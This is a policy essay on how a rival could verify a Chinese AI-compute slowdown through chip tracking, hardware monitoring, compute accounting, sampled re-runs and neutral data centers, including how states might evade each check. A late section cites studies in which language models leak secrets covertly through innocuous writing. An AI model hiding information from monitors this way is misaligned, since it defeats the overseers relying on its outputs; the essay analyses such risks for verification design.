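The draft treaty would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data center. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's executive council could cap annual production. If China kept 200,000 H100-equivalents and each lasted four years, it would need 50,000 replacements a year, about 6% of Huawei's 2026 output. A state would give up far more future computing power by accepting a cap at that level than by holding a single public demolition.

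Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because few factories can make them. China's supply chain is also concentrated, with SMIC as the leading manufacturer of advanced processors and CXMT as the largest memory maker. Inspectors at their plants could compare the number of processors and memory units produced with the number of finished chips that Huawei declares.

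Inspectors could not rely on counting one component, even one as scarce for Huawei as high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in most leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a more ordinary kind of memory, and that another third will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Inspectors who counted only the high-bandwidth memory leaving Chinese factories would expect about 240,000 chips in a year when Huawei makes 1.5 million.

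Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might build up computing power in advance to keep some of it unmonitored. A rival should therefore ask for several years of production and import records and look for a surge in the months before the state said it had slowed.

### Is scrapping old chips a sham?

A state could publicly destroy chips that it was about to retire. Nvidia claims that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, so an operator with access to them and a limited electricity supply might want to replace its old chips anyway.

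Old chips are more valuable in China because export controls make them hard to replace. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Scrapping working H100s would therefore be a bigger sacrifice for a Chinese company than for an American one.

The price of destroyed chips can overstate how much computing power a state has given up. If China scrapped every H20 it had legally imported, it would destroy chips that cost almost $18 billion, but only about 11% of the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A rival should ask what share of the state's total computing power is gone and how soon new chips will replace it.

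The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite, dealt with a similar problem. It named the warships each country had to scrap, many of them old or unfinished. But it also restricted building replacements, so scrapping even old ships helped limit the size of future fleets.

### How better methods wear away a cut

Even a permanent reduction in chips loses its effect as developers learn to train models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a 90% cut is offset after

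ln(10) / ln(*r*) years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall, which gives about 2.1 years. Their figure comes from a 2024 study, and most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is tenfold. The highest figure, about sixtyfold, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

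| Estimate | Annual fall in compute needed | Time to offset a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

These estimates are all uncertain because researchers often have to guess how much compute a model took to train. Ho's 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold. The sixtyfold estimate measures how quickly developers can match an existing capability, so it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier advances. It is still relevant to China, whose models usually trail the best American ones.

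Progress may also have sped up. OpenAI published data on how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of that improvement, so it is not a direct measure of efficiency.

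But a state that really gave up most of its chips might improve its methods more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A state limited to small runs would miss some of these gains. Its researchers could still copy methods published abroad, though, and Ho thinks much recent progress has come from better training data, which existing models can help produce.

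The 16-chip limit has the same weakness as a fixed cut. To keep providing the same protection with a threefold annual improvement, the limit would have to fall to about five H100-equivalents after one year and fewer than two after two years. With a tenfold improvement, it would have to fall below two within the first year, and inspectors would have to look for individual machines.

New chips and better methods also reinforce each other. Suppose China cut its stock from 2 million H100-equivalents to 200,000, but Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate and methods improved threefold a year. China could then regain the capability it had before the cut in about nine months. A production freeze would extend that to 2.1 years, and any longer delay would require slower research or further cuts. Barnett likewise concludes that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back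 progress for more than a few months.

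## What would monitoring hardware reveal, and what would the state give up?

If China kept most of its AI chips running, its rival would need evidence of what they were computing, which inspectors cannot get by looking at them. Some of that evidence could come from hardware-enabled monitoring, which uses functions built into AI chips, or devices attached to them, to record or limit what the chips do.

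| Device | What it measures | What a rival could conclude | Does it fit existing chips? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed records from the chip | Which code, data and model the chip ran | How the state produced a declared model or output | Partly, but insecure chips might need replacing | Early versions on sale, probably hackable |
| Location checks | How long the chip takes to answer a signal | The chip is within a certain distance | Yes, in some versions | Small tests |
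| Expiring licenses | Whether the chip has current permission to run | A hidden chip will soon slow down or stop | Mostly no | Proposals |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a building | Whether the traffic matches the reported work | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned parts | Designs and first pilots |
| Power sensors | Electricity use, heat and similar signals | Roughly how much computing took place | Yes | Meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished |

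In July 2025, Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to propose three layers of hardware monitoring: the chips' own security features, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a state would have to defeat all three to cheat. The researchers also propose three layers that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs.

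Their proposals are meant to catch violations that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for 60 days at 35% of full speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is nine times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a system that worked as intended could still miss a training run the treaty forbids.

### Records signed by the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software controls what the chip does afterward and can sign messages with a secret key stored in the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could use the key to sign a certificate for each job, confirming, for example, that a model came from particular code and training data. Secure boot might also prevent the operator from deleting certificates.

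A related feature, confidential computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result. A rival could use it to test a Chinese model without seeing the model's parameters, and China could read the test program in advance to make sure it revealed nothing else. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending such features, which are piecemeal today, to a whole data center and adding tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could check.

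Signed records would be the most precise evidence, because every other device infers a chip's activity from outside. But they are only as reliable as the chip's security, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. A government would have far more resources than a student and would possess the chips.

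Security can improve. Hackers once routinely broke the iPhone's protections, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. However, manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing 2 million insecure chips would cost $60 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

Two problems would remain even with better security. Nobody can reliably confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, which matters most when the manufacturer answers to the state under inspection. The monitoring software would also have to recognize a model or dataset that the operator had disguised.

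### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of a method for checking a server's location. Using 169 measuring points on the internet, the method placed a server with Nvidia's B200 chips within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and rejected all 11 decoy sites. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart but not neighboring buildings. The method needed no manufacturer's key or special access to the machine.

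The timing is useful only if the response comes from the right chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it. They propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead, and their method identified up to 100% of chips correctly in small tests.

Location checks would work well for chips that China had moved abroad as a deposit, because the host could confirm every day that they were still there. They would be less useful inside China. Precise location estimates need measuring points near the chip, so a rival would have to place some of its own in the country. China could also keep chips in an undeclared data center from responding, and the checks would not show whether a chip that responded was training a forbidden model.

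### Licenses that run out

An expiring license would make a chip slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digitally signed permission to continue. The verifier would sign only after checking the chip's records. Baker and colleagues point out that an undeclared data center would then soon become useless, even if nobody found it. No other device in the table limits hidden chips in this way.

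The longer a license lasts, the more computing hidden chips can do before it expires. Suppose a state hid 10,000 H100s just after renewing their licenses. At 35% of full speed, they would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 3.3 days, so a monthly license would leave time for nine training runs of that size. Preventing even one would require renewing licenses every three days, and a failed connection could then stop legitimate work.

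Licenses also need chips that their owners cannot modify without destroying them, which Baker and colleagues describe as a major technical challenge. The roughly 2 million H100-equivalents already in China were not built this way, so licensing would start with new chips, and only if their manufacturers took part. A rival would first have to trust that Huawei had not left the lock out of some of its chips.

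### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Taps between chips could reveal whether the traffic matches the job the state reported, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved problem. The comparison also requires unencrypted data or the decryption key from the state. In many clusters the fastest connections are proprietary or sit in the same package as the AI chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them before anyone could tap all the traffic.

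*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes tapping the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. A device on the cables would calculate a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically work backward from the hash to the data. The state keeps the data, and the rival receives only the hashes. If the rival later asks about a particular hour, the state must submit the matching data to a secure computer for checking. It cannot submit altered data, because the hashes would differ.

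This design makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the run. The device overwrites parts of network messages that could carry hidden information and changes when the messages are sent. Guards or cameras must ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses it. Guards would also have to search people leaving the building, since someone could carry a model out on a portable drive.

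Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. At full scale, storage would be a larger burden, because the state would have to keep the original data for as long as the agreement required. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link, a typical size for a data center's outside connection, can carry about 1,080 terabytes a day.

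Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* aims to keep the cost of the whole monitoring system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. For 2 million H100s at $34,000 each, those limits are $6.8 billion and $680 million. Cankaya also wants the system to take weeks or months to install and to use parts already on the market.

False alarms could be as damaging as missed violations. Cankaya expects such a system to check millions of jobs a day, and a cosmic ray can flip a bit and cause a false mismatch. If the system checked 5 million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would produce five false alarms daily. The two governments would need an agreed way to investigate them. Otherwise the rival might accuse an honest state, or a cheating state might pass off real violations as technical faults.

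### Measuring electricity

Power sensors offer a rougher check that depends less on the chips' security. Verifiers would estimate how much computing the chips did from the electricity they drew, then compare it with the work the state reported. Unexplained power use, or a reported job that seemed unusually slow, could indicate hidden work. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need better models of how much power a given job should use, and better ways to detect code written to mislead the check.

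The usefulness of power sensors depends on their margin of error. With a 10% margin, work equal to about 8,100 H100s running continuously could go undetected at Huawei's Horinger site. That much computing capacity could pass 10^24 FLOP within days, but would need more than five years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. Power sensors could therefore help rule out a very large hidden run at a single site, but could not enforce the draft treaty's cap.

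Measurement errors also add up across sites. If sensors had a 10% error across all 2 million of China's H100-equivalents, the unexplained work could equal the output of 200,000 of them, which could still do frontier training if linked together. Linking them across many cities without unusual network traffic would be difficult, so it makes sense to combine power sensors with network taps.

### What the 2026 pilots have tested

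Baker and colleagues outline plausible answers to every problem they found, but they expect that states could get around all three hardware layers until the research is much further along. The research had little funding at the time. One program for attached monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, roughly the price of 120 H100s. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged that states could not yet verify rules about data center computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

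In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that uses network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs samples of the reported work.

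Amodo has published results on one supporting part of this project, a method for wiping a computer's memory and proving that nothing remains. A secret model has to be stored between work sessions, so regular wipes would disrupt a hidden training run if taps stopped the operator from moving the model elsewhere. The verifier sends a starting number, which the operator's machine uses to calculate values that fill all of its memory. The verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. An operator who had kept a secret file in memory would be missing some of the values and would not have time to recalculate them.

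Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a first demonstration on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, that erased more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of working memory. The company estimates from measurements on an H200 server that wiping one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test drive slowed sharply after the first few gigabytes. These are corrected figures, since the original calculation left out part of the security requirement.

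Amodo hopes to leave less than a gigabyte of each machine's memory unwiped. That is far too little to hold a frontier model, but a thousand machines with a gigabyte each could hold a trillion-parameter model. Connected machines would therefore have to be wiped at the same time, and the verifier would have to account for the unwiped memory across the whole cluster.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing a wider set of devices on two servers with eight H100s each. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site in a government-funded research institute, where the servers continue to do ordinary work. Separate devices check the servers' identity, power use and network traffic, and another computer compares the readings with the operator's description of each job. The system should show where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded.

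The institute also runs the red team, which tries to defeat the system. Lucid does not see the red team's test plan in advance, and Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid's announced targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use with no more than 10% error, and detecting any unauthorized change in the chips' location. The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has announced no test results.

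An independent attack is much better evidence than a developer's own demonstration, because a state that wanted to cheat would also look for weaknesses the designers had missed. But the test covered only 16 chips. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale to 100,000, and that its system is not ready for a treaty.

### Why China distrusted the H20

China's dispute with Nvidia shows how badly a government can react to the idea of foreign monitoring. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets an outsider access or control a device. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly said the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips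 contained backdoors or kill switches.

The regulator's announcement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Chinese officials had a commercial reason to raise doubts because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the H20 itself, but better evidence about the politics of location tracking, which became a reason to distrust the chip while it was still only a proposal and not law.

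Some of China's concern would be reasonable even if the H20 had no backdoor. In typical designs, the chip's manufacturer decides which system software secure boot will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest transferring that authority to the verifier if the manufacturer is not trusted. For Nvidia chips in China, the United States or an international body would then have some control over the system software on Chinese computers. Using Huawei chips would ease China's concern but give its rival more reason to worry.

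### The American push to track chips

The Chip Security Act, the bill behind much of this dispute, dates from May 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of becoming law, that version would require exported AI chips to have a way to reveal whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose among several methods, including periodic audits and location signals. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance, which might give owners time to move their chips.

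The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

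By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act but had not yet done so. The Act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

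A ban on selling American chips to China would make tracking less useful for verifying a Chinese slowdown. If fewer American chips reached China legally, fewer chips there would carry American location functions, and China would rely more on Huawei and smugglers. Tracking that the United States imposed would also reveal little about China's intentions, because China would not have chosen it. China would reveal more if it volunteered to have all its chips tracked, including those that Huawei makes.

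### Remote shutdown, slower chips and military secrets

Expiring licenses would make the fear of remote shutdown much more concrete. A rival that controlled renewals could stop China's AI services during a trade dispute or a military crisis, which would hurt China as much if it were honest as if it were cheating. If China refused to accept licenses, that would therefore be poor evidence that it was hiding something.

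Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the danger. Any shutdown could require approval from several parties, or a known set of Chinese chips could issue the licenses while the rival monitored their communications. The second arrangement would let the rival see which chips had permission to run, but not stop them. It would no longer prevent a violation, but a rival that mainly wanted to know whether China had slowed might accept that.

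Monitoring can also slow chips down. Baker and colleagues found that designers often have to give up performance to gain security, and companies under commercial pressure usually choose performance. Chips would be unusable during a memory wipe. A weekly wipe of 43 minutes would take up about 0.4% of a chip's working time, while one of 24 hours would take up 14%. A passive tap causes almost no delay, but a device that rewrites messages would cause more trouble on the fast connections between chips than on the building's outside link.

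Military users would object most strongly. Location checks could reveal where the armed forces keep their computers, and a sudden rise in power use might give away preparations for an operation. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which openness that shows compliance may also make a state less secure. Monitors could reduce the exposure by reporting only whether a site passed or failed, but the armed forces would first have to be convinced that the monitors sent nothing else.

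### Devices that both sides can inspect

China would have less reason to fear a device that its own engineers had helped design. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use the same simple, published designs and keep the devices disconnected from the internet. Each side could watch the devices being made, scan them before installation and take apart a random sample. Without an internet connection, the devices could not easily send secrets abroad, and a foreign government could not easily send them all a command to shut down.

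Cankaya doubts that two rival states could ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Scientists working on nuclear treaties spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Cankaya's alternative is for each side to trust only its own computers, and to connect them with optical parts that contain no computing. One such part is a fiber splitter, in which fused strands of glass send the same light down two paths. The exchange would work as follows:

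1. The rival's tap calculates hashes of the data center's traffic.
2. A splitter gives China an identical copy of whatever the tap sends out.
3. China recalculates the hashes from its own records and confirms that the tap sent nothing else.
4. China's equipment retransmits the hashes on its own schedule, which removes any message hidden in their timing.
5. Another splitter lets the rival confirm that China did not change them.

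Some steps also need random numbers, and either side could hide a message in numbers it chose alone. To prevent this, each side in the related design by Cankaya and colleagues commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

This arrangement would answer much of China's complaint about the H20. The AI chips would need no foreign software, and the tap could not switch them off. If a device that retransmits all of a building's traffic failed, it could still cut the building's outside connection, so China would want spares and the right to bypass a broken device under supervision. The rival would still need people or cameras on site to check that nobody had moved the cables.

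Jointly designed devices would also need Chinese designers. Participants in a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley found almost no one in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties (Cankaya, *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*). China has many capable chip and security engineers, but until some of them have tried to break these devices, its government would have to take foreigners' word that they are safe.

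## Could a state report its computing under outside checks without giving away secrets?

A power meter or network tap can show that a data center was busy, but its readings are hard to interpret without a list of the work the machines were supposed to be doing. A state could provide that list through compute accounting. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, each data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and outsiders check it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left over for a forbidden training run.

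### Adding up the operations

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds

Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly an H100), ran at 40% utilization for 90 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, 31 times the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. About 320 of these chips could reach the limit in the same time.

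Outsiders can use the formula to test whether a claim is possible. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3.1, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,384 H100s. That would take 27 days at full theoretical speed and about 68 days at 40% utilization. If a developer claimed to have done the same work on the same chips in three weeks, at least one part of that claim would have to be wrong.

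Inspectors can count chips and measure time, but utilization is harder to check. If the operator of the 10,000 chips reported 30% when the true figure was 40%, the difference over 90 days would be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times the treaty limit. A chip's top speed also depends on how precisely it stores numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a report that left out the number format could be wrong by a factor of two.

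### What unverified reports are worth

Some governments already require reports of this kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Peigné and colleagues point out that both rules relied on the developers' own figures.

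A developer could evade the European rule with a small false entry. If its chips ran at 40% utilization and performed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it could report 30% and arrive at 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The developer has some reason to be honest, because the Commission can demand documents and impose large fines, and a former employee might tell a newspaper. If a Chinese company sent the same figure to a Chinese ministry, a foreign government would have little way of knowing whether either had altered it.

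Voluntary disclosures are often hard to check too. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims from 12 model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* judged 38.1% of 412 claims to be well supported, and only 26.3% of those about safety. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that the model a company had tested was the one it served to customers. The unsupported claims may have been true, but these findings mean that a state could publish a great deal about its AI work without giving a rival much to check.

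### What a checkable report would contain

The table shows a hypothetical 90-day report covering all 21.6 million chip-hours at the site with 10,000 chips. The third column gives the largest training run that each entry could hide if it were entirely false.

| Entry | Share of chip-hours | Largest run it could conceal | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering users' requests | 60% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Re-run a random sample of requests |
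| Permitted small training runs and experiments | 20% | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Re-run parts of them with the original code and data |
| Idle or under repair | 15% | 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Compare with power readings and seals |
| Unexplained | 5% | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | None |

The unexplained 5% would be enough for a forbidden run. To rule one out, the operator would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours. A cheating operator could also save its progress and continue in the next quarter, so over a full year the unexplained share would have to stay below 0.8%.

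For the whole of China, the margin is much smaller. The 320 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in a quarter are only 0.016% of the national total of 2 million, and no accounts are likely to be that precise. But a run on the scale of Grok 4 would need about 160,000 chips for the quarter, or 8% of the total. National accounts could therefore help rule out a very large run even if they contained some errors. A low cap would also need physical limits, such as slow connections between groups of chips.

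An operator could also use wasteful code to hide computing. If it reports 1,000 chip-hours for a job that an efficient program could finish in 800, it can use the other 200 for secret work. Baker and colleagues say that estimating how fast a given job should run is an open research problem.

Power readings alone cannot verify a state's report of its computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden work a trusted meter could rule out, but has to assume that the declared work ran. The operator also controls the number formats, the chips' clock speeds and how the chips idle, all of which affect how much computing a given amount of electricity can support.

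Software might be able to tell training from other computing work without reading secret data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a classifier by Rahman and Tajdari that detects training from measurements such as memory use and power consumption. Scher and Thiergart doubted this approach would succeed against a government trying to disguise its work, but they thought temporary access to the code would help.

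### Commitments made in advance

The state could hand over a hash of each record as soon as the work was done, as a network tap would for traffic. This hash, called a cryptographic commitment, is meant to stop the state from rewriting its records after learning which ones the rival wants to see.

Short records need extra protection. If a record contained only the number of chips a job used, the rival could hash every plausible number until one matched. The state would add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal the random number only when it opened the record.

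Peigné and colleagues propose that a developer commit to a model's design, starting parameters and training data before a training run begins. During the run, the developer's machines hash intermediate results, while network taps separately hash the traffic between machines. An auditor can then choose a step at random and require proof that the committed model and data produced the recorded results. Without the taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never took place.

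### Re-running a random sample

A checker needs to repeat only a small share of the work. The operator of the 10,000 chips would have to falsify about 3.2% of its chip-hours to disguise a run of 10^24 FLOP as something else. A random sample of just 71 chip-hours would have a 90% chance of including a false one. If the run were hidden among 2 million chips, the sample would need to be about 14,300 chip-hours. Seven chips running all quarter could repeat that many, although just loading a frontier model takes many chips at once.

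This calculation assumes that a false record fails when checkers re-run it. But an operator could enter one genuine job twice, and both copies would pass, so checkers would also have to look for duplicates.

An honest operator can also fail the test, because chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If checkers accept approximate matches, a cheat can hide information in the differences. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya showed that most of this variation comes from how the operator sets up its hardware and software. A checker who knows the setup can reproduce a model's answers exactly, often on different hardware and without slowing the original system.

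Training takes longer when it must be exactly repeatable. Peigné and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on eight H100s with a small Llama model. DeepSeek says it already trains repeatably with minimal loss of speed, so the requirement would not be entirely new to Chinese developers.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that would let the state show that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing its data or anything else. Existing methods are far too slow for frontier training, and Peigné and colleagues quote an estimate that they would increase the cost of training about 500,000-fold. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that a full proof can take hundreds of seconds even for a single answer from a model with billions of parameters. They propose a method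 that needs less computation, in which the operator commits to every intermediate step of the calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen steps between the question and the answer.

Peigné and colleagues believe a similar use of sampling could make zero-knowledge checks of training practical, and that a working demonstration could be ready in about 36 months. They have not yet built the full system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. Their design also doesn't cover "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. It would need to be extended to cover these models, which include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of China's best known.

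### A data center that both sides control

Until such proofs are practical, some computer other than the state's own has to process the secret data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a way to do this in its July 2025 report by Harack and colleagues. The process would work as follows:

1. In the state's data centers, trusted hardware produces hashes of the code, data and models in use.
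2. The state later sends the matching data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes and run tests whose code both sides have read.
4. Both governments receive the verdict and nothing else.

The hashes could come from confidential-computing features in existing chips or from narrow-purpose devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread. The devices can also use older, simpler chip technology, which is easier for both sides to inspect.

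Both sides would guard the neutral data center, and nothing would enter or leave without their agreement. Each might reserve the right to erase or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building. States could also run ordinary AI work there, so their data would not have to travel to be checked.

The Oxford report estimates that states could verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, even under some unfavorable conditions, such as rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. However, Harack and colleagues know of no public solution to some of the security problems such a building would face. Scher and Thiergart similarly call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". Even if the five years had begun in July 2025, the system would not be ready until 2030, which is too late for a state that wants to prove a slowdown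 now.

In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own computers. The state and its rival would each re-run the sample and cross-check the results under rules that limited what either side learned. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a related design as mostly an engineering task that needs no fundamental breakthrough, which is more optimistic than the Oxford report. But the two governments would still have to get confidential data safely into the checking site, and Cankaya identifies this as a key difficulty.

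*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a different test, which examines the outputs that leave the building. A checker picks an output at random and measures how well a permitted computation would have predicted it. If the prediction is nearly perfect, the output can contain little hidden information from a secret project.

### How much would the checks leak?

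Even yes-or-no verdicts can reveal secrets if the rival can ask enough questions. Suppose it could ask whether a model had more than a chosen number of parameters. Each answer would halve the range of possibilities, and 20 answers would single out one value among about a million. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance on which questions the rival could ask and how often.

The risk of leaking secrets is greater if an AI model does the checking and writes the report in its own words. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave language models a secret and asked them to write about something else. Their writing made it possible to pick the secret from two options up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Models with 3 or 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, while those with at least 12 billion reached 83–84% in two model families. Telling a model to hide its secret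 did not prevent leaks, because avoiding the subject was also a clue. One model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a furious trader smashing furniture.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model's harmless answers carry some information about a secret it has correctly refused to reveal. AI agents, which can use tools and act for a user, also make simpler mistakes. The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, such as customer support, in which no one tried to trick the agents. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the three completed every task both correctly and safely.

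Sealed hardware would not stop these leaks, because the secrets are contained in answers that the system is allowed to give. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a second model to find secrets in each answer and a third to remove them by rewriting it. The system also pads its answers to a fixed length so that response time reveals nothing. A simpler protection for a treaty would be to limit the checking model's output to "pass" or "fail". Each verdict could then reveal at most one bit, even if the model handled secrets badly.

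Some disputes would still need human judgment, and human assessors would remember what they saw. Harack and colleagues suggest that these assessors also report only a verdict, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from outside the building. Afterward, the assessors might be barred from working for any government or major AI company for several years. Harack and colleagues also consider isolating them for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

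China has some experience with controlled access to commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues note that Huawei has let foreign governments examine its source code in secure facilities. A military model would be far more sensitive. For military computers, the report suggests putting the chips in a shipping container, which both sides would inspect and seal before the state moved it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence about the computing done inside it. The report calls this idea highly speculative, partly because sounds or electrical signals in the data could give away the location.

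### Who could run the checks?

Whoever runs the checks must keep the state's secrets and report violations even under political pressure. The table compares four candidates.

| Third party | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations body | Could speak for many countries | Slow to create, with many members seeking access |
| Neutral state | Offers a site outside both countries | Vulnerable to pressure and foreign intelligence services |
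| Joint secretariat | Each side can watch the other's staff | Either side can cause a deadlock |
| Audit firm | Available quickly, used to confidential work | Depends on fees and on its home government |

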